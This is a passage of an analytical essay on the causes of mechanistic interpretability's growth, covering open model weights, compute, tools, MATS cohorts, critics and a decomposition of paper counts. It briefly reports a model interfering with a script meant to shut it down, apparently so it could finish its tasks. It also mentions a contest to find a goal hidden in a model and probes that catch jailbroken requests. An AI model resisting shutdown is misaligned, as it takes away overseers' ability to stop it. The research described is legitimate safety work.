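The students and software engineers who took up the subject with a laptop and some rented computing time also needed a model to study. Training a large one cost far more than they could afford, so they relied on open weights.

A chat service doesn't give researchers the access to a model that mechanistic interpretability needs. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, which introduces the National Deep Inference Fabric, users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can send and receive text but can't observe or alter anything in between. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. The first step requires the weights or activations, and the last usually requires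 intervening on the model, which a chat user can't do.

In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the prompt "The truth is the". They set three neurons in one of its middle layers to a high value at the last word, which reversed the meaning of the model's answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". This intervention takes three lines of code, but it requires access to those neurons.

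A company could let outsiders inspect a model's activations while keeping its weights secret, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues urge AI companies to do so. Anthropic had such a system, Garçon, by 2021, but only for its own staff. Everyone else had to use models with published weights. In 2025 perhaps 70 of the field's couple of hundred people worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, taking the inventory's figures for both as upper limits, so well over half the field probably depended on open weights.

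### How much computing power does a study need?

The first constraint is memory. In the usual 16-bit format each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes just to store them. Large models run on GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning, and the most powerful GPUs commonly found at universities have about 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Memory for the weights | Hardware needed, at a minimum |
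|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | about 0.1 | 0.2 GB | A laptop |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 16 GB | One mid-range GPU |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 54 GB | One 80 GB GPU |
| A 70-billion model | 70 | 140 GB | Two 80 GB GPUs |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 810 GB | Eleven 80 GB GPUs |

Typical studies use models from the upper rows. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how language models count the letters in a word, used Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion weights on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) used seven open model families, taking from each one's latest release the largest model that would run on a single A100, the biggest GPU the researchers had.

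Searching for circuits gets harder as models grow. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) treats a model as a network of nodes, with one node for each attention head, one for each layer's block of neurons, and one each for the input and the output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has 144 + 12 + 2 = 158 nodes, with 32,491 connections between them. The Llama 2 model in the same study has 1,058 nodes and 49 times as many connections (1,592,881). Each run also takes roughly 76 times as much arithmetic, because the model has about 76 times as many weights. Testing every connection separately would therefore take about 3,700 times as much computing. Researchers have faster approximate methods, but the extra computing is one reason GPT-2 is still popular years after better models replaced it.

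### What became available, and when

| Year | Release | What outsiders could newly do | Made for this kind of research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Take apart a model that writes fluent text, on an ordinary computer | No |
| 2022 | TransformerLens (Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom) | Read or overwrite activations in many GPT-style models with the same few lines of code | Yes |
| 2023 | Pythia (EleutherAI) | Compare sizes of one model trained on the same data, and watch a circuit form in copies saved during training | Largely |
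| 2023 | Llama (Meta) | Study models much closer in ability to commercial chatbots | No |
| 2023 | Neuronpedia | Look up features in a web browser without running a model | Yes |
| 2024 | Gemma (Google) | Study capable models small enough for one modest GPU | No |
| 2024 | Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 (Alibaba) | Test a finding in strong models from under 1 billion to over 70 billion weights | No |
| 2024 | Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind) | Examine features in Gemma 2 without first training sparse autoencoders | Yes |
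| 2024 | NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (Northeastern University) | Experiment inside models too large for a university group to run | Yes |
| 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind) | Do the same as with Gemma Scope in the newer Gemma 3 models | Yes |

TransformerLens mostly saved people time. Before it, a researcher who wanted to overwrite an activation had to work out how each model's code named and arranged its parts. The library converts different models into one standard format, so an experiment written for GPT-2 needs little change to run on Llama. The conversion makes loading slower. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B, while other libraries took 5 or 6. Most users would happily accept that delay to save days of programming.

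The NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric removed the need for researchers to load a model on their own hardware, which better software could not do. A researcher writes an experiment on her own computer and sends it to a cluster that already has the model in memory. The cluster applies her changes during the model's computation and returns the results. The model itself stays unaltered, so other researchers can use the same copy. Remote runs were faster than local ones for models of 3 billion weights or more, mainly because the weights were already loaded. The service is free for users with a US affiliation or collaborator, while the NNsight software is available worldwide.

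### Which models do the papers study?

If new releases drove the growth, one would expect most researchers to use them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues checked this using the 184 papers that ran experiments on open transformers, out of 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability. They recorded the largest model in each paper and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects on which guessing earns about 25%. Among papers published since February 2023, when the first Llama was released, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more.

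The gap in size also widened. In 2019 and 2020 the median published model was 2.7 times as large as the median model researchers studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Most researchers evidently weren't waiting for stronger models, since they kept using weak ones after stronger ones came out.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built their platform to close this gap, so they had a reason to emphasise it. Their sample, the works cited in one survey, may not be typical, and it ends in 2024, before the field's accepted papers rose from 27 to 100. A few models, mostly relatives of BERT, had no published score, so the team estimated their scores from models of similar size. Some later studies use newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reran an experiment first done on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, then extended it to Llama 3.1 8B.

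The best evidence that research clusters after a release comes from work on syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) collected 337 papers, published up to July 2025, on what transformers know about syntax. The number of papers a year rose sharply after BERT's release and peaked in 2022. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together for 58%. Graichen and colleagues attribute this to BERT's early availability, good performance and suitability for many questions. A single open model can evidently shape research on a topic for years.

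After 2022, however, the yearly number of papers fell, just as far better open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen became available. It may have recovered in 2025, when the first seven months put the year on course to pass 2024. Open models also didn't shift this research towards model internals. Graichen and colleagues sorted the papers into tests of behaviour, probing and mechanistic studies, and the only significant trend in the mix was a decline in probing, which they suggest was due to growing awareness of its limitations. Researchers may have lost interest in grammar, so this is weak evidence about other subjects, but it shows that a better supply of open models isn't enough to produce more interpretability papers.

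Neither survey counts papers month by month after each release, which would test the explanation directly. The timing of the 2025 jump fits the open-weights explanation, because Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma Scope all came out in the summer of 2024, shortly before authors began submitting those papers. But it fits the arrival of students drawn in by ChatGPT equally well.

### What happened when biologists got cheaper materials

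Open model weights came out during a boom that was attracting people anyway, so their effect is hard to isolate. Economists have had more success isolating the effect of access in biology, where researchers depend on one another's cell lines, microbes and laboratory animals, and where access sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to how interesting the material was.

Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which store living materials, check their identity and send them to any scientist who asks. Important materials are more likely to end up in such a centre, so simply comparing citations would be misleading. They therefore looked at materials transferred from smaller collections to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest centre, for reasons unrelated to demand. They compared 108 journal articles that first described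 these materials with 108 similar articles whose materials hadn't moved, controlling for each article's own level of citation, its age and the calendar year.

Citations to the articles rose by 57% to 135% after the move, depending on the statistical model. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, the gain was 70% for articles in leading journals and 116% for those in lesser-known ones. Certification may explain the difference, because a material from an obscure source was a risk unless somebody had checked it. Biologists had learned this in the 1970s, when they found that a cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of others. Open weights need almost no such checking, because everybody who downloads Pythia 6.9B gets the same numbers. The team that reran the Pythia experiment had to repair much of the original code, but it knew it had the right model.

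A second case is Cre-lox mice, engineered mice developed by DuPont that let scientists switch genes on inside particular types of cell. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made certain engineered mice cheaper for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on those mice with research on mice that the agreements didn't cover. Follow-on research increased, and much of the increase came from newcomers, described in Philippe Aghion's Collège de France slides as authors or institutions that had not cited the original mouse article before. The subject matter also widened. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, keywords that no earlier paper citing the same mouse had used became more common after the agreements.

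Both studies make it likely that open weights drew new people into mechanistic interpretability and widened the range of questions they asked. They are weaker evidence of how much the field grew. Citations to an article can rise because scientists switch to its material from another, so a whole subject may gain much less than any single article. Even a 135% rise is only a 2.35-fold increase, while the number of mechanistic interpretability papers at the main conferences rose 7.7-fold between 2023 and 2025.

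The first open models should have had a larger effect than the resource centre, because they gave access to outsiders who had none, whereas the centre made biologists' awkward access easy. But by 2023 anyone could already download GPT-2, so the newer releases improved an existing supply, much as the resource centre did.

### Open since BERT

Open weights were not enough to make mechanistic interpretability grow quickly. Google published BERT's weights in 2018 and OpenAI published GPT-2's in 2019, but the main conferences accepted only 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023. One of the field's best-known results came from GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". "Interpretability in the Wild" described the circuit responsible in 2022, about three years after the model became publicly available.

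This is a strong objection to the idea that open weights explain when mechanistic interpretability grew. It is a weaker objection to the idea that they helped cause interpretability research in general, given how quickly BERTology followed BERT. Barez and colleagues write that transformers and BERT increased both the need and the opportunity for such research. Access seems to have produced growth fairly promptly in 2018, so the later growth under the name "mechanistic interpretability" needs an additional cause.

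Access to stronger models could still be the additional cause, but it doesn't explain the delay well, because most researchers hadn't moved to those models by 2024. BERT fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation, so people who worried about powerful AI had little reason to study it. Outsiders couldn't examine anything resembling the systems that worried them until Llama came out in 2023.

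Open weights were probably necessary for most of the field's present size but had little to do with when it grew. Without them, a student who became curious about language models because of ChatGPT in 2023 could have tested a model's behaviour but could not have looked inside it. But open weights were already available in 2019, and what had changed since then was the student's curiosity.

### Weights that companies released and tools that the field built

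OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba would have released their models regardless of how many people worked on mechanistic interpretability, so those releases are an outside cause of the field's growth. TransformerLens and Neuronpedia exist because people in the field wanted them, so they are feedback and belong to the increasing-returns account.

Some cases are harder to classify. EleutherAI had released language models before Pythia, but it designed Pythia for analysing how models change with size and training. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers used the company's computing power to make Gemma Scope, which they built to study a model that Google had released for general use. A reasonable test is whether each resource would exist if the field had stayed at its 2020 size. Llama clearly would. The National Deep Inference Fabric probably would not, because a government agency wouldn't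 pay for a shared instrument without researchers waiting to use it.

The classification affects how much growth is left to explain. Mechanistic interpretability papers grew about 2.0 times as much as language-model papers between 2023 and 2025. If easier access accounted for a factor of 1.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, a factor of about 1.3 would remain.

| Source of the easier access | Removed as an outside cause | Left for increasing returns and everything else |
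|---|---|---|
| Companies' weights only | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Half each | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| The field's own tools only | 1 | 2.0 |

An estimate of increasing returns should include the effect of the field's own tools, since they are one way researchers are supposed to make one another more productive, but not the effect of companies' weights, which the field didn't produce.

Even so, TransformerLens probably didn't produce increasing returns for long. It came out in 2022, when the field had perhaps a few dozen researchers, and it saves the thousandth user about as much time as it saved the thirtieth, so its effect looks mostly like a single rise in A. As the field grows, b stays above 1 only if researchers keep producing better tools or the tools take less work per person as more people use them.

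The shared platform does get cheaper per group as more groups use it. Ten groups that each ran their own copy of Llama 3.1 405B would need at least 110 GPUs, but if they shared one copy they would need 11, until there were so many users that they had to queue. Furman and Stern make the same point about resource centres, which spread the fixed cost of checking a cell line over everyone who orders it. A larger field also has more people to improve its tools. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Callum McDougall for writing an NNsight tutorial for ARENA, a training course, and Zhengxuan Wu for adapting pyvene, another library for editing activations, to run on NNsight.

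These savings probably contributed little to the growth up to 2024, because most researchers studied models small enough to run on a single GPU and did not need to share one.

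## Did it grow because it suited newcomers, academics and funders?

Open models and free software don't by themselves explain why a student would choose interpretability, since she could also use them to build a chatbot. Interpretability may suit people at the start of a career, who can finish a small project quickly and show it to an employer. It may also be unusually easy for outsiders such as professors, reviewers and funders to understand. Either advantage could make a field grow even if its researchers did nothing to make one another more productive.

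### Three months from beginner to researcher

Nanda advises beginners who already know some Python and basic machine learning to spend at most a month on the essentials, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, he advises working in sprints of a week or two and dropping a project after each sprint unless it is going very well. Someone following this timetable full time would be choosing her own research projects by about the third month.

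A newcomer needs little mathematics beyond linear algebra. Nanda told Wiblin that he sometimes meets people who think they must take a maths degree first, when they instead need to be able to reason fluently about what a matrix equation means.

Beginners also get feedback quickly. In one of Nanda's exercises, the beginner asks a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs GPT-2 small on them, and records the activations in a middle layer. She subtracts the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones to get a list of numbers that should represent happiness. Then she adds that list to the activations while GPT-2 writes something new, and asks another model to rate how happy the text is. If the rating goes up, the experiment has worked. The ARENA course teaches the standard techniques through similar coding tutorials, starting with a small transformer that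 the student builds from scratch.

In winter 2023–24, Nanda asked applicants to MATS, the mentorship programme for AI safety researchers, to spend about ten hours trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Another mentor, David Dalrymple, asked applicants for their favourite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system. Someone new to research could attempt Nanda's test over a weekend, whereas Dalrymple's assumes advanced mathematical training.

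Nanda also told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability has better teaching material than newer areas such as AI control. He expects it to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with the rest of AI safety, partly because it is "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that draws clever people in whether or not it is the best use of their time. He gives no figures, but he leads one of the field's main teams and has little reason to exaggerate.

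His career advice probably affects the workshop figures. He tells beginners that public research is their best credential, wherever they did it, and that people overestimate how good a workshop paper has to be. If they listen, they submit projects that beginners would once have kept to themselves. Papers per person would then rise even if researchers weren't helping one another.

Language models may raise output in the same way. Nanda takes on about eight MATS scholars every six months, and he told Wiblin that his most recent group was notably more productive than earlier ones. He guesses that language models had become good enough to speed them up, since a model that explains things well helps a newcomer more than an expert. Such a speedup would raise A in the formula Y = A × N^b.

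### How much did the training programmes add?

MATS gives the best figures on newcomers. Its *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Kidd and Vaughan, 2024) covers a cohort of 63 scholars, chosen from 429 applicants. Of their final talks, 52% were on interpretability and 37% were on mechanistic interpretability. If each scholar gave one talk, about 23 people were working on mechanistic interpretability. Insiders' impressions of the field's growth imply that it had about 46 people in 2023 and 96 in 2024, so those scholars may have equalled a quarter to a half of it.

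Some of those researchers would have worked on alignment without MATS. When scholars were asked what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said a job at a technology company that didn't involve alignment. The programme moved the second group into the field, but it probably only made the first group better at something they were already doing.

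Drew and colleagues thought mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and planned to cut its share at MATS. They worried that MATS, with about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, could accidentally steer the whole field. Interpretability of all kinds accounted for 44% of scholars' research that winter, and MATS aimed for 35% the following summer. *MATS Mentor Selection* (Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports that 87 people then applied to be mentors in winter 2024–25 and asked for 223 scholars in total, when MATS expected to take 80. MATS accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied.

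The cuts let us check whether MATS drove the later growth. MATS supported about 80 people in winter 2025, 98 that summer (MATS, *Summer 2025*) and 87 the next winter (MATS, 2026). If 35% of each group worked on interpretability, that is 28, 34 and 30 scholars, compared with 28 in winter 2023–24. The number hardly changed while submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose 5.6-fold. MATS could have mattered a great deal to the field in 2023, but its intake can't explain the jump to 801 papers. Its graduates may have recruited others, which would be feedback.

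These shares are also weak evidence of what newcomers want. A commenter on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* argued that a cohort's interests result from the programme and its selection process, since MATS chooses the mentors and the mentors choose the scholars. However, interpretability was also the most popular subject among the 1,331 people who applied for the next two rounds. Applicants respond to the mentors on offer too, but their preference makes it less likely that MATS was pushing reluctant people into the subject.

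Demand for places then grew much faster than the programme. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, roughly five times as many as in winter 2023–24, and it made about 120 offers, roughly twice as many. Applying had become easier, because applicants now filled in a general form before answering any mentor's questions, and the total covers every subject in AI safety. Still, about 2,000 people a round now want to do AI safety research and don't get a place. They can still work through the tutorials and send a paper to a workshop, and some of the extra solo-authored papers in 2026 may be theirs.

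### What mentoring costs the mentors

Training newcomers takes time from the people best able to do research. When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said that taking one more scholar would detract from their own projects. Far fewer mentors than expected found that the programme had advanced their research agenda.

Suppose a senior researcher working alone writes three papers a year. She takes on two scholars, helps each of them write one paper, and has time for only two of her own. The group produces four papers, but output per person has fallen from 3 to 1.3. A field that is absorbing newcomers quickly should therefore have low returns for a while, even if it gains later when the newcomers need less help and start to mentor others. Mentors said the programme had improved their mentoring by 18% on average, so part of the time they spend on scholars is an investment in later work.

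### Were there jobs at the end?

Interpretability had few jobs for the number of people trying to enter, but the prospect of a job could attract people before any job exists. Nanda's September 2025 list of places to apply had six employers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Transluce, Goodfire and the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute's team wasn't hiring at the time, and his team at DeepMind hoped to start hiring in early 2026. The 2025 inventory of AI safety staff listed 122 people under interpretability.

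Most MATS graduates seem to have stayed in AI safety. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of 72 alumni from the first four programmes were working on alignment, some independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, but even if everyone who didn't reply had left, 36% would have stayed. Neither figure is specific to interpretability. A later survey had 123 replies, but its employment data are hard to use because they put 94% of one cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% of the same cohort at leading AI laboratories.

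In the later survey, graduates most often said they had gained technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Credentials seem to have mattered to them about as much as skill. In the earlier cohort, over 60% of scholars named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, more than named any other obstacle, which gives people a strong reason to write papers. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of scholars had published something by the end of the extension or within a few months of it, counting forum posts and code as well as papers.

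Pay was probably less important. MATS paid its winter 2023–24 scholars $4,800 a month, but earlier graduates said they would have come for $2,160 on average, and more than a third said they would have come for nothing. These graduates had enjoyed the programme, and the survey didn't include people who couldn't afford to attend. Even so, the answers suggest that many came because the work interested them.

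### Results that outsiders can see

In one of the field's most memorable demonstrations, David Bau's group edited a language model in 2022 so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the change had affected more than one memorised sentence. People can follow this result without knowing what an activation is. In 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of its Claude model in which researchers had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge.

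Demonstrations like these can persuade people of more than researchers have established. Nanda told Wiblin that the Eiffel Tower edit probably didn't replace the old fact but added a new one strong enough to override it. If someone tells the edited model that she loves the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, it may answer Rome. Nanda still thinks the research was valuable, and he uses it as a warning that several explanations can fit the same striking result.

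The field's own speakers feel the pressure to simplify. In *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda says he feels an "implicit social pressure" to make the research sound clean and somewhat optimistic when he gives a talk, though it is messy and the whole project may be doomed. He also told 80,000 Hours about the contest in which teams looked for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with a sparse autoencoder won so quickly that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. But a team without access to the model's internals came second, ahead of another team with interpretability tools.

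Recognition from academics and the press mostly came after the field had begun to grow. The organisers of the 2024 workshop called it a lagging indicator. *MIT Technology Review* put mechanistic interpretability on its list of ten breakthrough technologies for 2026, by which time the field had hundreds of researchers. The listing may attract more students, but it can't have attracted the researchers whose work led to it.

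The field doesn't fit academic review especially well either. Nanda complains that most machine-learning research treats progress as raising a score, while interpretability researchers often study a few cases closely and have no score to report. The research that did fit could already be published, since NLP conferences had accepted large numbers of interpretability papers by 2020. A better fit with academic norms may explain why work moved from forums to conferences around 2023, but it doesn't explain well why so many more people took up the subject.

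When research is easy to judge, funders can see its failures as well as its successes, and Open Philanthropy had become less enthusiastic about interpretability by 2025. Submissions kept rising anyway, which suggests that by then the field's appeal to students mattered more than its appeal to funders.

### The critics

Critics have argued that these attractions will draw people to a subject whether or not the work is worth doing. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs courses for people entering AI safety, made an early version of this argument in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce AI risk and found most of them unconvincing, often because a simpler method would do the same job.

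John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, extended the complaint to the whole field in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024). He compares researchers to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. In his account, this doesn't require anyone to be cynical. People who attempt the hardest problems usually get nowhere and leave, while those who choose easier problems get results, which bring them funding and students who learn to choose the same kind of problem. After a few years, most researchers are working on the easy problems.

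Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made the most direct attack on the field in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They say that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade, and they list methods that excited people and then disappointed them. In one case, the sentences that most strongly activated a particular neuron in BERT showed a clear pattern, which vanished when researchers used a different set of sentences. In another, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled a single task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

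They also argue that the goal is unreachable in principle. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. An explanation that short must leave out the rare cases, where a model is most likely to do something dangerous. If a paragraph could capture the model, nobody would have needed to build such a large model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that people keep joining partly because the field is an "attractor" for researchers with tidy, mathematical tastes, who want a complete account of how a machine works. They say the attention it receives should depend more on its track record than on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them.

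The critics' list of failures is weaker than it looks, because it includes saliency maps, which Olah coined the word "mechanistic" to distinguish his work from. Their argument about size counts against explaining a whole model, but an investigator who wants to know whether a model has one hidden goal doesn't need to explain the rest of it. Hendrycks also helped develop a rival approach, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons and which many people would now count as mechanistic interpretability. Whether or not the critics are right about the field's value, their explanation of its growth could be correct.

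### The replies

Nanda accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that the ambitious vision of fully understanding a model "just hasn't worked out very well", and that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. But he doesn't want the field scaled down. He says he once saw a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one.

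His best example of practical value is the probe. His team found that when a user tricks a model into answering a harmful request, the model still represents the request as harmful, and a simple classifier trained on its activations can detect this. Probes take so little compute that they can run on every conversation. He admits that few people have yet tried to fool them, and that they are much older than mechanistic interpretability. The example therefore counters the claim that research on internals has produced nothing useful, but it is weaker evidence that the field's growth since 2020 produced this benefit.

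Another of Nanda's examples supports Segerie. Researchers had seen a model interfere with a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the maths problems it had been given. When he told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting. The team ended the investigation there without using any of the field's special methods, which Nanda called slightly embarrassing.

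Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that in late 2025 his team moved from reverse-engineering models towards problems that matter for safety in current models, with tasks that test whether a method helps. This answers only part of Wentworth's complaint. The team now starts from the problem instead of the method, but researchers may still choose tasks because they can test them on today's models.

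Nanda also thinks that people who worry about neglected problems treat researchers as too interchangeable. He is motivated by quick feedback, finds the puzzles beautiful and thinks he would be much less effective in another field. He advises anyone who feels indifferent about the field to choose a less crowded one. If he is right, some of the people who joined because they liked the work are also better at it. That good match between people and subject would raise output per person whatever the size of the field.

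### Bandwagons and safe topics

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura studied similar growth in biology, asking why so many laboratories turned to oncogenes, the genes that can make a cell cancerous. She defined a bandwagon as many people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem. In her account, oncogene research spread because it came as a standard package of theory and techniques. The theory gave scientists something to look for, and the new techniques for cutting and copying DNA gave them a way to look for it. Laboratories with quite different interests could apply the package to their own material.

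Fujimura described a problem as "doable" when scientists can fit the experiment to what their laboratory can do, and fit both to what the wider world will support. Mechanistic interpretability has offered students such problems since about 2023. The idea that a model stores features and combines them into circuits gives them something to look for, and patching and sparse autoencoders are ways to find it. They can start at home with open models and ARENA's tutorials, and people concerned about AI safety are an audience for their work.

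The comparison is useful, but it doesn't cleanly separate the explanations. A standard package is also a shared tool, and shared tools are one way researchers are supposed to make one another more productive. Fujimura adds that a package can spread before anyone knows whether it will solve the problem that justified it, because it lets people start work.

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2015) offers a reason why newcomers would stay with the package. Foster and colleagues traced which chemicals scientists had studied together in millions of biomedical abstracts, and distinguished papers on known relationships from papers that introduced new ones. The innovative papers were more likely to have a large impact, but the extra reward didn't make up for the risk of failing to publish, so a scientist who needs publications does better, on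 average, with a safe topic.

Nanda advises newcomers to extend an existing paper for their first project, and he says they often work on questions that experienced researchers have abandoned. He told Wiblin that some people still interpret small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, which was popular three years earlier. People would behave this way if they chose topics because they seemed low-risk.

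The safe-topic explanation works only for the later growth, however. In 2021 mechanistic interpretability had no workshop and almost no employers, and posting findings on LessWrong did little for an academic career. Many of the people who posted there joined the field because they feared advanced AI. Careers became a plausible motive around 2023, once there were courses, mentors and some jobs.

### When results disappoint

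If people join because the field is becoming more productive, fewer should join after a leading method fails. A failure should matter much less if they join because the work is doable and makes a good credential, since a student can still finish a project and publish it.

The field went through such a test in 2025. In March, Nanda's team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, then the most popular method. Hendrycks and Hiscott published their attack in May, and in September 80,000 Hours released the interview in which Nanda said the original ambition had not worked out. The workshop received 320 submissions in August and 801 for its next edition the following spring. A beginner needs only about three months to start her own research, so people deciding whether to enter the field had plenty of time to react.

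This favours the career explanation, but an advocate of increasing returns has good replies. Sparse autoencoders are only one method, and others, including a newer way of tracing circuits, were doing well. News of a setback may take more than a year to reach students, especially if their courses still teach the older methods. The boom in language models and the spread of AI writing tools would have raised submissions anyway.

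A better test would compare neighbouring subjects. Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability's advantage over newer areas such as AI control, including its better teaching material, can change quickly. If AI control's courses become as good, and newcomers move there while interpretability researchers still produce as much per person as before, ease of entry was the main attraction. If newcomers still choose interpretability, something else about the field must be drawing them.

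## How much growth is left for increasing returns to explain?

Each explanation so far accounts for some of the growth. To see how much is left, we have to measure their contributions on one scale, and we can't add those contributions because growth factors multiply.

The workshop's submissions rose 5.6-fold between 2024 and 2026, from 143 to 801, while ICML's rose 2.6-fold. The forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* supports the ICML figure. It lists 9,473 submissions for 2024, close to the total implied by ICML's published acceptance rate.

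If the workshop had only kept pace with ICML, its submissions would have grown from 143 to 372. The field's own growth multiplied that by a further 2.15, to 801. The share of the 658-paper increase that came from general growth depends on which factor we apply first. If we apply general growth first, it accounts for 229 papers, or 35%. If we apply the field's own factor first, submissions go from 143 to 308, and general growth accounts for the other 493 papers, or 75%. Neither order is more correct, because both kinds of growth happened at once.

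Logarithms divide the growth the same way whatever order the factors are taken in, because they turn multiplication into addition. Base-2 logarithms count doublings. The workshop's submissions doubled 2.49 times and ICML's doubled 1.38 times, which leaves 1.11 doublings that general growth doesn't account for. General growth therefore accounts for 56% of the workshop's growth. Using accepted ICML papers instead of submissions changes little, because the conference accepted about 27% of submissions each year. ICML (2025) lists 3,260 papers in the main programme, compared with 2,610 the year before and 6,552 the year after.

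### How the answer moves with the series

The same calculation gives a lower figure for papers at the five main conferences. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of mechanistic interpretability papers grew 3.7-fold and the total number of papers grew 1.4-fold, according to the counts in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*. That is 1.89 doublings against 0.46, so general growth accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in mechanistic interpretability.

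| Series | Growth | Compared with | Growth of the comparison | Share of doublings covered | Factor left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop submissions, 2024 to 2026 | 5.6 | ICML submissions | 2.6 | 56% | 2.2 |
| Conference papers, 2024 to 2025 | 3.7 | All papers | 1.4 | 24% | 2.7 |
| Conference papers, 2023 to 2025 | 7.7 | All papers | 1.6 | 24% | 4.7 |
| Conference papers, 2023 to 2025 | 7.7 | Papers on interpretability in general | 2.7 | 48% | 2.9 |
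| Conference papers, 2023 to 2025 | 7.7 | Papers with a language-model keyword | 3.9 | 67% | 2.0 |

The comparison with interpretability in general is the least certain. Khanbayov and Kurban report only that the topic peaked at 4.4 times its 2022 paper count, so the table assumes that the peak came in 2025 and that growth was steady. Interpretability still outgrew machine learning as a whole, where the number of papers grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025.

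General growth thus accounts for between a quarter and two-thirds of the field's growth, depending mostly on what counts as general. Comparing the field with all papers shows how much faster it grew than machine learning as a whole. Comparing it with language-model papers also removes growth due to the shift of attention towards those models, which would have drawn in some interpretability researchers even without increasing returns.

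The workshop and conference figures also cover different years. The conference counts stop in 2025, before ICML's submissions doubled. They also start from very few papers, so chance affects them more.

### Don't subtract AI-written papers twice

Removing solo papers from the workshop's total before dividing by ICML's growth lowers the remaining growth factor from 2.15 to 1.8. But ICML received AI-written papers too, so this partly corrects for them twice.

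By the organisers' count, ICML's submissions grew 28% in 2025 and doubled in 2026. Another year of 28% growth would have brought about 15,500 submissions, and the actual total was 1.6 times that. (The 2025 figure leaves out papers that the organisers rejected without review, and the 2026 figure may not, so the jump may be slightly smaller.) Suppose AI tools caused all of that 1.6-fold difference and inflated the workshop's total by the same factor. Without them, the workshop would have grown 3.5-fold and ICML 1.6-fold, so the workshop's growth would still be 2.15 times ICML's. Correcting only the workshop's total would wrongly reduce that ratio to 1.35 (3.5 divided by ICML's uncorrected 2.6) and remove most of the field's apparent lead.

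The correction for AI writing should subtract only the amount by which it affected the workshop more than ICML. Nobody seems to have published that amount, and Arditi and colleagues ran their detector on the workshop's papers, not on ICML's. The figure of 1.8 would be right if solo authorship hadn't risen at ICML, which is unlikely given the 13-fold rise in solo papers at the journal TMLR.

### Why the other causes can't simply be subtracted

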